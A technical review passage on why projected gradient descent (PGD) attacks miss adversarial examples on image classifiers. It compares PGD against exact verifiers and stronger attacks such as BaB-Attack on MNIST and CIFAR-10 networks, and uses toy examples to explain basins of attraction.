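PGD therefore needs a substitute gradient, computed as if the step function were smoother than it is. One common choice passes the gradient through unchanged when the weighted sum $r$ is between −1 and 1 and sets it to zero otherwise. Jia and Rinard instead multiplied the gradient by $1 - \tanh^2(r)$, which shrinks gradually as $r$ moves away from 0. On one small network, this change alone raised PGD's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%. They then replaced $r$ with $\alpha r$ and, at the start of each training epoch,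 chose the $\alpha$ that made PGD most successful.

Better substitutes also produced more robust networks. On the larger CIFAR-10 architecture at 8/255, exact accuracy was 11.13% with the blocking rule, 14.70% with the tanh rule and 20.08% with the adjustable one. The share of attackable images that PGD missed fell from 48% to 43% and then to 31%. In a further experiment, the verifier supplied adversarial examples for training images on which PGD had failed, during the last ten epochs of training. This raised exact accuracy to 22.55%.

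Even with the adjustable rule, PGD missed 30% to 51% of the attackable images on the small networks. On the larger networks, which also had the verifier's help in training, it missed 31% to 66%:

| Data | ε | Accuracy without attack | PGD accuracy | Exact accuracy | Attackable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 66% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 55% |
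| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 31% |

Jia and Rinard also tested each network at several radii, which separates the effect of the test radius from the effect of training. On the small MNIST network trained for a radius of 0.3, PGD missed 37% of the attackable digits at a test radius of 0.1, 43% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.3. These values are exact, so unfinished proofs did not cause the rise, although a step size that did not grow with the radius might have. Training for a larger radius reduced the share that PGD missed. At a test radius of 0.1, it missed 51% on the small network trained for 0.1 and 37% on the one trained for 0.3. Training for a large radius therefore does not seem to explain why PGD misses more at large radii on binarized networks. It is still unknown whether the same is true of the ReLU networks that Tjeng and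 colleagues tested.

### When PGD ranks two networks in the wrong order

The results for binarized networks show that PGD can miss adversarial examples more often on one network than on another, so PGD alone may not reveal which of the two is more robust. The next table compares pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained for a small radius (0.1 or 2/255) and the other for a large radius (0.3 or 8/255). Both are tested at the small radius.

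| Network | PGD accuracy, small-radius training | PGD accuracy, large-radius training | Exact accuracy, small-radius training | Exact accuracy, large-radius training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 93.47% | 91.74% | 89.29% | 90.24% |
| MNIST, large | 95.47% | 94.82% | 91.68% | 93.71% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 33.70% | 33.88% | 26.13% | 32.18% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 38.22% | 32.45% | 30.49% | 31.20% |

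In three of the four pairs, the network trained for the small radius has the higher PGD accuracy, but the other network is more robust. In the large CIFAR-10 pair, the less robust network's PGD accuracy is almost 6 points higher. The networks trained for a small radius usually classify more unperturbed images correctly, which raises their PGD accuracy, and PGD also misses more of their adversarial examples. Jia and Rinard trained each network only once, so another training run might change the ranking found by exact verification. The ranking is settled for these weights and test images because the verifier finished every image.

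A comparison of substitute gradients produced another reversal. The tanh rule gave slightly higher PGD accuracy than the adjustable rule (24.98% against 24.69%) but lower exact accuracy (14.70% against 20.08%). This is weaker evidence about PGD in general, because PGD used each network's own substitute gradient, and the attack on the tanh network may have been worse.

PGD accuracy can also rank ReLU networks in the wrong order. On MNIST at 0.3, the network of Xiao and colleagues has a PGD accuracy of 92.05%, slightly above the 90.91% of the small network trained on interval bounds, but its exact accuracy is at least 8 points lower than that network's. Different PGD settings could explain this, since an attack with 40 steps is much weaker than one with 200 steps and 10 restarts. It is still a practical problem, because papers often compare PGD accuracies that different groups obtained with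 different settings.

### Recent certified training

The newer methods that combine adversarial training with interval bounds usually use a seven-layer convolutional network. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions and reported both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, the share of images with a completed proof. For the certified networks, they calculated accuracy under attack from the adversarial examples found by PGD together with those found by a complete verifier. The remaining difference between the two accuracies therefore consists of undecided images and does not measure how many images PGD alone would have missed. With MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for instance, accuracy under attack was 67.69% and certified accuracy was 64.41%.

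In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) offer a more useful comparison, between an adversarially trained network (the teacher) and a second network with the same architecture (the student). One loss term trains the student to give perturbed images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original images, and a second tightens the student's interval bounds. They tested both networks with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks, and tried to certify both networks with α,β-CROWN.

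| Data | ε | Student under AutoAttack | Student certified | Teacher under AutoAttack | Teacher certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 41.99% | about 0% |

On the MNIST student at 0.1, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most two of the 10,000 digits. We can infer almost nothing from this about the teacher, whose exact accuracy could be 98.97% or far lower. The "about 0%" figure is a rough estimate based on the first ten images. The verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds each, which would happen about 6% of the time even if it could certify a quarter of all images.

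A network with low certified accuracy may still have high exact accuracy. Melis and colleagues retrained De Palma's method, CC-Dist, in the same setup for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-Dist had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). This resembles the reversals among binarized networks, but the exact accuracy of CC-Dist could be anywhere from 59.80% to 69.97%, so either network might be more robust.

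The size of the gap depends partly on the settings chosen for training. Melis and colleagues varied the weight on the interval-bound term for TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. As they lowered it, accuracy under attack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Kaulen and colleagues note that MTL-IBP becomes plain adversarial training at one extreme of its settings, and they warn against judging a method by a single configuration. A small gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy may therefore reflect the published configuration more than the training method.

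### Why small gaps may not carry over to ordinary networks

Exact results exist only for networks on which a verifier can finish, and these are mostly networks trained for that purpose. Such training limits how many ReLUs can switch within the ball, so the network is closer to linear there and the gradient at one point is a better guide to the rest. Mao and colleagues report that certified networks have less fragmented loss surfaces, which should also help PGD. Both points suggest that PGD does better on these networks than on ordinary ones, but Xiao and colleagues found a large gap at 0.3, so this may not always hold.

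In Xiao and colleagues' experiments at 0.1, the evidence about the gap disappears as the network becomes more ordinary. Each row of the table below adds one change to the previous row. The verifier had an hour per image in the first row, where the exact result covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image in the others.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | PGD accuracy | Exact accuracy lies between | Images PGD certainly missed |
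|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 1,518 | 95.04% | 19% and 96% | unknown |
| Penalty on large weights | 505 | 95.25% | 82.17% and 95.25% | 0 |
| Small weights set to zero | 503 | 95.38% | 89.13% and 94.93% | at least 45 |
| Rarely switching ReLUs removed | 278 | 95.12% | 91.58% and 94.45% | at least 67 |
| Penalty on unstable ReLUs | 101 | 95.13% | 94.33% and 94.38% | at least 75 |

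PGD accuracy hardly changes from row to row. Going up the table, the number of proven misses falls from 75 to zero, but the verifier also times out on more images, and it can't expose a miss on an image it doesn't finish. The fall therefore doesn't show that PGD works better on more ordinary networks. For the network with adversarial training alone, the verifier proved 19 of the 100 images robust, showed that 4 were not, and left 77 undecided after an hour each.

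## Why PGD misses an adversarial example that exists

The final image of a PGD run depends on where the run starts. The starting points that lead to the same final image make up that image's basin of attraction. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a run succeeds if and only if it starts in the basin of some adversarial example. With one random start, the chance of success is therefore the share of the perturbation ball that these basins cover. If they cover very little of it, PGD usually fails. An exact solver has no starting point, so it can still find the adversarial example.

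### An example with one input

Let the original input be $x = 0$ and the radius 1, so that the ball is the interval $[-1, 1]$. The network has two classes, and its margin is

$$m(x) = 0.2 + 0.5\max(0,\, x+1) - 3.5\max(0,\, x-0.6)$$

At $x = 0$ the margin is 0.7, so the network classifies the original input correctly. Between −1 and 0.6, only the first ReLU is on, and the margin rises from 0.2 to 1.0. Above 0.6 the second ReLU is also on, and the margin falls steeply to −0.2 at $x = 1$. It crosses zero at $x = 0.933$, so adversarial examples fill the last 3.3% of the interval.

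PGD moves in whichever direction lowers the margin. From any start below 0.6, it moves left, away from the adversarial examples, and ends at $x = -1$ with a margin of 0.2. From a start above 0.6, it moves right and ends at $x = 1$ with a margin of −0.2. So 20% of starts succeed, which is six times the success rate of picking points at random.

More steps would not help the failed runs, because they have already reached the lowest margin they can without first increasing it. A different loss would not help either, because with two classes cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls. An attack that always starts from the original input fails every time.

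### Why restarts stop working

With one input, restarts solve the problem, because the chance that 20 random starts all fail is only about 1%. But suppose there are $d$ inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the margin is

$$M(x) = 0.2\,(d-1) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} m(x_i)$$

The slope for each input depends only on that input, so PGD moves each one left or right independently. An input that ends at 1 contributes −0.2 to the sum, and an input that ends at −1 contributes 0.2. If all of them go right, the total is $-0.2d + 0.2(d-1) = -0.2$. If even one goes left, the total is at least 0.2. A run therefore succeeds only if every input starts above 0.6, which has probability $0.2^d$. For five inputs, the possible outcomes are:

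| Inputs that end at 1 | Final margin | Share of starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 41.0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.032% |

Only one start in 3,125 succeeds, so 500 restarts find the adversarial example about 15% of the time. In most of the other cases, the lowest margin over all 500 runs is 0.2, which a researcher could easily mistake for the true minimum. With ten inputs, only about one start in ten million succeeds.

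An exact solver has a much easier task. The ReLU that computes $\max(0, x+1)$ never switches off inside the ball, so each input adds only one unstable ReLU. Five inputs therefore allow at most 32 activation patterns, and the solver doesn't have to go through them. The triangle relaxation limits the unstable ReLU's output to at most $0.2(x+1)$, so the relaxed margin for one input is at least $0.2 - 0.2(x+1)$. This bound is lowest at $x = 1$, where it equals the real margin of −0.2. The first linear program therefore returns the adversarial example without any split, however many inputs there are.

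This example is artificial in several ways. The inputs don't interact, and the only adversarial examples lie in one tiny corner of the ball. If all 784 pixels of a digit had to start in the right fifth of their range, PGD would never succeed, yet it found adversarial examples for most of the attackable digits on the small certified networks of Tjeng and colleagues. In a real network, many different combinations of pixel changes can cause the same error, and a pixel that first moves in the wrong direction can turn back once other pixels have moved. The relaxation also happens to be exact in this example, which makes the solver look better than it is. The example shows how PGD can miss an adversarial example that is easy to find by other means, but its success rates are not estimates for real networks.

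Real networks seem to have many separate basins. When Mądry and colleagues compared the final images of PGD runs around the same original, the images were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle, so a run that had reached one could not climb to the other. The five-input example has the same dips between its corners, but its margins range from 1.8 to −0.2, whereas Mądry and colleagues found similar losses at all the end points.

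### Misses near the edge of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues studied which adversarial examples PGD misses on their four small convolutional networks, which had certified training for radii $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 to 0.4. They grouped the attackable digits by minimum distortion (the distance to the nearest adversarial example), in steps of 0.01, and ran PGD once on each digit from a random start. PGD was very successful when this distance was small, but on all four networks its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached $\varepsilon$.

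Their explanation is that when an adversarial example is nearby, more of the ball is usually adversarial, which makes the basins larger. The same happens in the one-input example. If its margin started to fall at 0.1 instead of 0.6, with the same slopes, the nearest adversarial example would be at 0.35 instead of 0.933, and 45% of starts would succeed instead of 20%.

Gradient attacks overshoot only modestly on average, which also implies that most misses are borderline cases. But Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could therefore deliberately train a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the ball, and that this network would appear robust under PGD.

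Distance only partly explains why PGD misses adversarial examples. Among digits with the same minimum distortion, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger radii, as long as that distortion was well below the smaller training radius. A larger ball alone should make PGD succeed more often, because it leaves more room for adversarial examples beyond the nearest one. Either training for a large radius shrinks the basins in some other way, or the PGD settings were less suitable for the larger balls.

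Using only one start per digit also makes the success rates ambiguous. If PGD succeeds on half the digits in a group, each start might have a 50% chance on every digit, in which case 20 starts would miss only about one digit in a million. Or PGD might nearly always succeed on half the digits and almost never on the rest, in which case restarts would hardly help. Telling these two cases apart would take many runs on each digit.

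### Starting in the right direction

Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence that restarts don't help much on the hard images. Where their Carlini-Wagner attack had overshot, they moved the starting point a small step from the original image towards the nearest adversarial example, and gradient descent then converged to it. Random steps followed by gradient descent did not help significantly. In their most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest example for most target digits, as it does at $x = 0$ in the one-input example.

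Random steps are probably so much less useful because the images have so many pixels. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length ($28 = \sqrt{784}$) along the line to the nearest adversarial example, and half the time it moves the wrong way.

Carlini and colleagues' observation shows that the gradients on those images were usable and that the attack failed because of its starting point. Wang, Chen and colleagues found something similar for PGD itself in the experiment described earlier, where better starting points succeeded after random ones had failed. Carlini and colleagues do not say how long the steps were or how many images they tried, so their observation does not show how common the problem is.

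Zhang and colleagues found that starting PGD from an image that almost fools the network did not help. They had collected perturbed images with small positive margins, and PGD could not improve on them because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them. In the five-input example, the margin is 0.2 when four inputs are at 1 and the last is at −1, which is the lowest margin of any unsuccessful run. The last input has to increase to reach the adversarial example, but PGD never takes that route because it raises the margin to 1.0 before the margin starts to fall.

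PGD can miss an adversarial example partly because a gradient describes only the current linear piece of a ReLU network. The gradient at $x = 0.59$ is the same whether or not the slope reverses at 0.6. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) introduces an attack that also accounts for changes in the activation pattern. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it succeeded on 27.93% of images, compared with 4.92% for PGD. PGD therefore missed at least 82% of the attackable images, though a difference this large could be partly due to weak PGD settings.

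### When the gradients are uninformative

In the examples so far, PGD follows correct gradients to a poor local optimum. It can also fail because the gradients are useless. If every ReLU in a layer is off, small changes to the image don't change the output, so the gradient is zero. Binarized networks are an extreme case because their step functions make the true gradient zero almost everywhere.

Using cross-entropy as the loss can also make PGD fail when a network is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the negative gradient of the margin times the probability of the wrong class. At a margin of 20, that probability is about two billionths. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size would not matter in exact arithmetic, but rounding can distort such small numbers or turn them into zeros.

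*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that read paper ballots, showed without an exact solver that PGD can miss adversarial examples. The largest radius in the study was 255/255, which lets every pixel take any value. The ball then contains images of every class, so every image has an adversarial example and accuracy under attack should be 0%. On one architecture, every iterative attack that used cross-entropy, including PGD, left accuracy above zero and so must have missed some of these examples. One variant of PGD with momentum left accuracy at 16%.

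Some training methods make gradients less useful without making the network robust. Logit pairing, for example, trains a network to give similar scores to pairs of images. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that two versions of it made the loss harder for PGD to maximize but provided no robustness. PGD with default settings therefore missed adversarial examples that it found with many restarts and a thorough search over its settings.

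### When the attack stops too soon

A run may also stop while it is still making progress, or a researcher may try too few starting points. This happened on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where PGD found many more adversarial examples with more steps and restarts.

Extra computation does not always help much. Marro and Lombardi ran their combination of seven attacks with two settings, one thorough and one much faster. On MNIST, the mean overshoot was 4.1% with the thorough settings and 4.7% with the fast ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.2% and 2.0%, respectively. Combining different attacks made a much bigger difference, as PGD alone had overshot by far more. Zhang and colleagues also found images on which PGD missed an existing adversarial example even with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts.

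Too few restarts and poor local optima are hard to separate as causes, because enough random starts will hit any basin that has some volume. In the five-input example, 10,000 restarts succeed 96% of the time. With ten inputs, reaching 95% would take almost 30 million restarts. Whether we attribute a miss to too few restarts or to poor local optima therefore depends on how many restarts we can run. Too few steps is easier to distinguish, because the loss is still rising when the run ends.

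### Telling the causes apart

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six ways in which gradient attacks fail and give an automatic test for each. Four of the tests bear directly on the causes above:

- **Missing gradients:** the gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error.
- **Noisy gradients:** the loss changes by at least 10% on average within a tiny distance of the image.
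- **Too few steps:** at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps.
- **Poor local optima:** the attack still fails after the limit on the size of the perturbation is removed.

Another of their tests detects a programming error. They found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image of a run, even when only an earlier image was adversarial. Basins don't cause this kind of miss, and saving the best image from each run prevents it.

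A run from $x = 0$ in the one-input example passes the tests for gradients and steps but fails the test for poor local optima. To the left of −1, both ReLUs are off and the margin stays at 0.2, so the attack remains stuck even with no limit on the perturbation. However, this result depends on the network's behavior outside the ball. If a third ReLU made the margin keep falling to the left of −1, the unlimited attack would find an error there and the run would pass this test too. The network would be unchanged inside the ball, so PGD would still miss the adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing every test does not rule out a more successful attack.

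A PGD run whose loss levels off and whose successive gradients agree could mean either that the image is robust or that PGD is stuck. Durgule recorded PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of several small networks. The average loss curves levelled off before the twentieth step, and successive gradients agreed to a similar extent on adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy.

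An exact verifier can distinguish these two cases with certainty, unlike the tests above. But it does not show why PGD failed, because any of the three causes can result in a failed attack on an image that has an adversarial example.

A researcher can investigate why PGD missed an adversarial example by starting it at points between the original image and the example the verifier found, much as Carlini and colleagues did. If PGD succeeds from some distance away, the gradients are usable and the original starting points were poor. If it fails even from points right next to the example, uninformative gradients are more likely. Running the original attack for longer tests whether it had too few steps. Tjeng and colleagues do not report such tests, so it is unknown how many of PGD's misses on their networks come from each cause.

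### What theory guarantees

Theoretical results give PGD some support, but mostly for networks with random weights. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that PGD quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss, with high probability, under these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer and random weights, as it would before training.
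- Its units use softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of the ReLU.
- The ball uses l2 distance, and both its radius and PGD's steps are small enough.
- The number of hidden units grows at least as fast as $d^{5/2}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

For 784 pixels, $d^{5/2}$ is about 17 million. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this is not an exact requirement, but the networks on which PGD was compared with exact verification are far smaller.

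In Deng and colleagues' proof, the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so a PGD run keeps making progress until it reaches the surface. The surface has no saddle points, where a run could stall without reaching a maximum. The proof also shows that the run avoids the points where the loss is lowest and converges once it is near a local maximum.

However, PGD can reach a local maximum of the loss and still miss an adversarial example, as the runs that end at $x = -1$ do in the one-input example. For an even smaller radius, Deng and colleagues proved that the surface has only one local maximum, which is then the global one. In such a small ball, the gradient points in almost the same direction everywhere. The equivalent case for a ReLU network is a ball with no unstable ReLUs. The score difference between the correct class and any wrong class is then linear, so PGD finds its exact minimum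 if it targets each wrong class in turn.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower from input to output. They proved that for most of these networks and most inputs, an adversarial example exists within an $\ell^2$ distance proportional to the input's norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds one. This helps explain why gradient attacks so often succeed on ordinary networks. The result is weak evidence about robustly trained networks, because robust training changes the weights to remove the adversarial examples that such attacks find.

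Deng and colleagues also tested how training affects the search, using a convolutional network on MNIST. They started PGD at local minima of the loss, the worst possible starting points. PGD escaped easily after the network had a few rounds of adversarial training, but took significantly longer after many rounds. They expect the loss surface to become very complicated late in training, so the guarantees are weakest for the fully trained networks that researchers use PGD to test.

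## How much of the gap stronger attacks close

PGD may miss adversarial examples because gradient search doesn't suit some images, or because researchers give it too few steps and restarts. To find out which, researchers can run attacks with far more compute than usual, then run a complete verifier on the images where they still fail. Zhang and colleagues did this to find hard test cases for BaB-Attack, their attack that searches over activation patterns instead of pixels.

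They tested eight networks, labelled A to H, on all 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They first ran three attacks on the images that each network classified correctly:

- Multi-targeted PGD aims at each wrong class separately. It had 1,000 steps and 500 restarts.
- PGD with output diversified sampling, with the same numbers of steps and restarts, chooses starting points that change the class scores in random directions. The runs therefore start from more varied outputs than random pixel changes would give.
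- AutoAttack combines versions of PGD that tune their own step size with FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients.

An image that survives 500 runs of 1,000 steps has withstood 500,000 gradient steps, 12,500 times as many as a single 40-step run. α,β-CROWN then tried to prove the surviving images robust, and only those that remained undecided went on to BaB-Attack.

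### Two networks on which the gap closed

Networks G and H are the two CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues had verified, and the two papers give identical accuracies on unperturbed images. Combining their tables shows how the earlier PGD attack compares with the stronger attacks:

| Network | ε | Error under earlier PGD | Range from mixed-integer solver | Error under stronger attacks | Exact error |
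|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, small convolutional | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% to 50.20% | 49.85% | 49.85% |
| H, residual | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% | 77.56% | 77.56% or 77.57% |

Network G misclassifies 3,914 images without any perturbation, and the stronger attacks succeeded on another 1,071. α,β-CROWN proved all the others robust, so the stronger attacks missed none and the exact error is 49.85%. The earlier PGD had missed 162 of the 1,071, or 15%. On network H, the earlier PGD missed 104 of the 463 images on which the stronger attacks succeeded, and only one image is still undecided. The use of a weaker attack therefore accounts for nearly all of the old attack gap on these two networks.

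The stronger attacks also found adversarial examples that the mixed-integer solver had not found in 20 minutes per image. They succeeded on 27 of the 31 images that the solver left undecided on network H, but on only 1 of the 36 it left undecided on network G.

It is unclear which change to the attack mattered most, because Zhang and colleagues report only how many images the three attacks broke together, and the settings of the earlier PGD are unknown. The improvement could have come from more restarts, targeting each wrong class, or a different loss. Some of it could also have come from Square, the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. The comparison shows that attacks on the pixels can find almost every adversarial example on these networks, but it doesn't show that gradients alone are enough.

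Both networks were also trained for certified robustness, which makes them easier to verify and probably easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues did not retest the MNIST networks on which PGD had missed up to 43% of the attackable digits, so we don't know whether stronger attacks would close those larger gaps too.

### How BaB-Attack searches

For the images that survived, BaB-Attack searches a verifier's branch-and-bound tree as follows:

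1. Diversified PGD supplies a pool of near misses, which are perturbed images with small positive margins. The pool keeps those with the smallest margins, provided that their activation patterns differ.
2. The attack chooses eight ReLUs and splits the perturbation ball on all of them at once, which gives $2^8 = 256$ regions. α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin in each region, using a GPU to process many regions together.
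3. It discards regions with a positive bound and draws a limited number of the others at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds. It then splits each chosen region on eight more ReLUs and repeats the selection. This is called beam search.
4. It passes promising regions to a mixed-integer solver before all their ReLUs have been fixed. To make these problems smaller, it also fixes every ReLU that has the same state for all the near misses in the pool. This shortcut is called diving.
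5. In parallel, it searches around individual near misses. It fixes most ReLUs to their state at one near miss and leaves free those on which the pool disagrees. The solver finds the lowest margin that the free ReLUs allow, and any new near miss goes back into the pool.

In step 3, the probability of keeping a region with lower bound $b$ is proportional to $e^{-0.1b}$, so a region with a bound of −20 is about 2.7 times as likely to be kept as one with a bound of −10. Very negative bounds can be loose, so the random choice sometimes keeps regions with less negative bounds instead.

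The five-input example from the previous section shows how step 5 can succeed where PGD fails. PGD succeeds there only if every input ends at 1, and its best failed runs have four inputs at 1 and one at −1. Suppose the pool contains two of these near misses, one with the fourth input at −1 and the other with the fifth at −1. The unstable ReLUs of the first three inputs are on in both, so the attack fixes those three and leaves the other two free, which leaves four activation patterns. One of them has all five ReLUs on, and its lowest margin is −0.2, at the adversarial example. The solver can find this point without crossing the region of higher margins that stopped PGD.

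Diving and local search can also exclude an adversarial example by fixing a ReLU in the wrong state, and beam search can discard the region that contains it. The image is therefore still undecided if BaB-Attack fails. Zhang and colleagues note that beam search could be made complete by going back to discarded regions, but this would often take too long.

### What the strongest pixel attacks still missed

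BaB-Attack ran for up to an hour per image and found an adversarial example for at least one undecided image on each of the other six networks. The ranges in the table come from the published counts.

| Network | ε | Accuracy without attack | Undecided before BaB-Attack | Broken by BaB-Attack | Exact robust accuracy lies between | Attackable images missed by the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
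| A, MNIST | 0.3 | 97.94% | 47 | 20 | 81.71% and 81.98% | 1% to 3% |
| B, MNIST | 0.3 | 96.33% | 616 | 32 | 67.46% and 73.30% | 1% to 21% |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.63% | 151 | 3 | 47.48% and 48.96% | 0.2% to 8% |
| D, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.73% | 265 | 1 | 49.65% and 52.29% | 0.1% to 14% |
| E, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 74.18% | 914 | 6 | 44.35% and 53.43% | 0.3% to 31% |
| F, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 63.14% | 1,207 | 26 | 9.00% and 20.81% | 0.6% to 22% |

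On network A, α,β-CROWN proved 8,171 images robust and the three attacks broke 1,576, leaving 47 undecided. Its exact robust accuracy was therefore between 81.71% and 82.18%. BaB-Attack then broke 20 of the undecided images, which lowered the upper limit to 81.98%. The three attacks had broken at least 97% of the attackable images and left an attack gap of at most half a percentage point.

The result for Network B is less clear. This network is an adversarially trained version of the small convolutional architecture that Tjeng and colleagues and several later groups used. The three attacks missed at least 32 attackable images, and as many as 616 if none of the undecided images is robust. The low proven share can't be used as an estimate of the true share, because it depends on how good the search was. A mixed-integer solver with the same one-hour limit found adversarial examples for only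 20 of the 616 images, and a better search might find them for more than 32.

How much remains unknown depends heavily on the training method. Networks C, D and E have the same architecture and radius as network G, but were trained adversarially, in one case with a certified loss mixed in. The same attacks and verifier left between 151 and 914 images undecided on these networks, compared with none on G. Stronger attacks are therefore known to have closed the gap on G, the certified network, but nobody knows how much of it is left on the other three.

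The paper's main text describes network F as adversarially trained, but its appendix describes ordinary training. The appendix is probably right, because the attacks broke two thirds of the correctly classified images on F and only about a quarter on C, D and E. F also has the widest range of possible exact robust accuracy, from 9% to 21%.

### Near misses mattered more than the tree search

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of BaB-Attack to see which ones mattered. The counts for network A cover the 20 images that the full attack broke, and those for network B cover all 616 undecided images.

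| Version of the attack | Broken on A | Broken on B |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by lower bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided search with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided search with local search | 20 | 31 |
| Full attack | 20 | 32 |

On network B, adding local search to the guided beam search raised the number of broken images from 6 to 31. Local search starts from near misses, most of which originally come from PGD. In many of these cases, PGD had probably reached an activation pattern relatively few ReLUs away from an adversarial example's pattern, but couldn't make the last changes. A hybrid attack can use gradients to get close to an adversarial example and a solver to make the remaining changes.

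Six further attacks mostly failed on the undecided images. Square, run with more queries and restarts than usual, broke four images on A and three on B. A stronger version of AutoAttack broke two on A, and an attack that models a distribution of perturbed images broke one on B and one on F. The other three attacks broke none. AutoAttack already includes a weaker version of Square, so some of the remaining misses were due to attack settings.

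One of these failures is weak evidence about gradient search, however. The version of PGD with momentum took 20 steps of 2/255 each, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.16, about half the radius of 0.3 used on MNIST. Many adversarial examples were therefore out of reach from the original image.

When BaB-Attack succeeded, it took 36 to 167 seconds on average, while most gradient attacks took a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for images that faster attacks can't break, on networks small enough for a verifier to handle. They did not design it for large vision models.

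### Solving one linear region at a time

The linear-region attack that Croce and Hein published in 2018 also searches activation patterns, but it looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of testing a fixed radius. Let $x$ be the original image and $Q(y)$ the linear region around another point $y$, where the score of class $j$ at any image $x'$ is $v_j \cdot x' + a_j$. For each wrong class $j$, the attack solves

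$$\min_{x' \in Q(y)} \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_j \cdot x' + a_j \ge v_c \cdot x' + a_c$$

where $c$ is the correct class and the pixels must also stay in their valid range. This is a convex quadratic program, which a solver can solve exactly. With l-infinity distance it would be a linear program. If no point in the region satisfies the condition, the attack moves on to another region.

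There are far too many regions to check them all, so Croce and Hein's attack checks at most 1,531 per image with their settings. It starts from an adversarial example found by DeepFool, a fast attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function, and moves it back towards the original image until it lies on the decision boundary. It then samples random points around several of the closest adversarial examples found so far and solves the problem in the regions that contain those points. It alternates this broader search with one close to the current best example.

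On the two small MNIST networks described earlier, the linear-region attack matched the exact distance for all 50 test images, whereas the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack had overshot it by up to 45%. The linear-region attack took about two seconds per image on one network and less than half a second on the other, while Croce and Hein's implementation of the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds. A fast attack can therefore find the closer adversarial examples that CW missed on these networks, though the networks are extremely small, with 50 and 65 hidden units.

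They also tested 18 larger networks, with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units. On 16 of them, CW's adversarial examples were on average 1.3% to 9.0% farther away than those of the new attack. CW was slightly better on average on the other two, both ten-layer MNIST networks, but on one of them it found no adversarial example for 61 of the 500 images.

An attack that solves each linear region exactly can still settle in the wrong part of the input space, much as PGD does. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, CW found an adversarial example less than half as far away as the one Croce and Hein's attack found for at least one image. Croce and Hein reran their attack on the 79 images where it had done clearly worse than CW, starting each run from the previous result. After seven runs, it had overtaken CW on 24 of them and was still improving slowly.

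### Giving PGD a better direction

Wang and colleagues kept PGD for the final search but changed how they chose its starting point. Their interval attack computes bounds on the network's output over a small box around the current image. If these bounds prove that the box contains no adversarial example, the attack enlarges the box, up to about half the radius of the perturbation ball. It then moves the image according to the slope of the bounds. After a set number of moves, it runs PGD from the resulting image.

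The one-input example from the previous section shows why this helps. Its margin rises until $x = 0.6$ and then falls to −0.2 at $x = 1$. From a start at $x = 0.5$, PGD moves left and fails. Over the box from 0 to 1, parallel linear bounds give

$$0.7 - 0.9x \;\le\; m(x) \;\le\; 1.54 - 0.9x$$

Both bounds fall as $x$ increases, so the interval attack moves right, towards the adversarial examples. When the attack starts from $x = 0$, however, the largest allowed box reaches only to 0.5. The network is linear within that box, so the attack moves left, as PGD does. The bounds can help the attack only if the activation pattern changes within the box.

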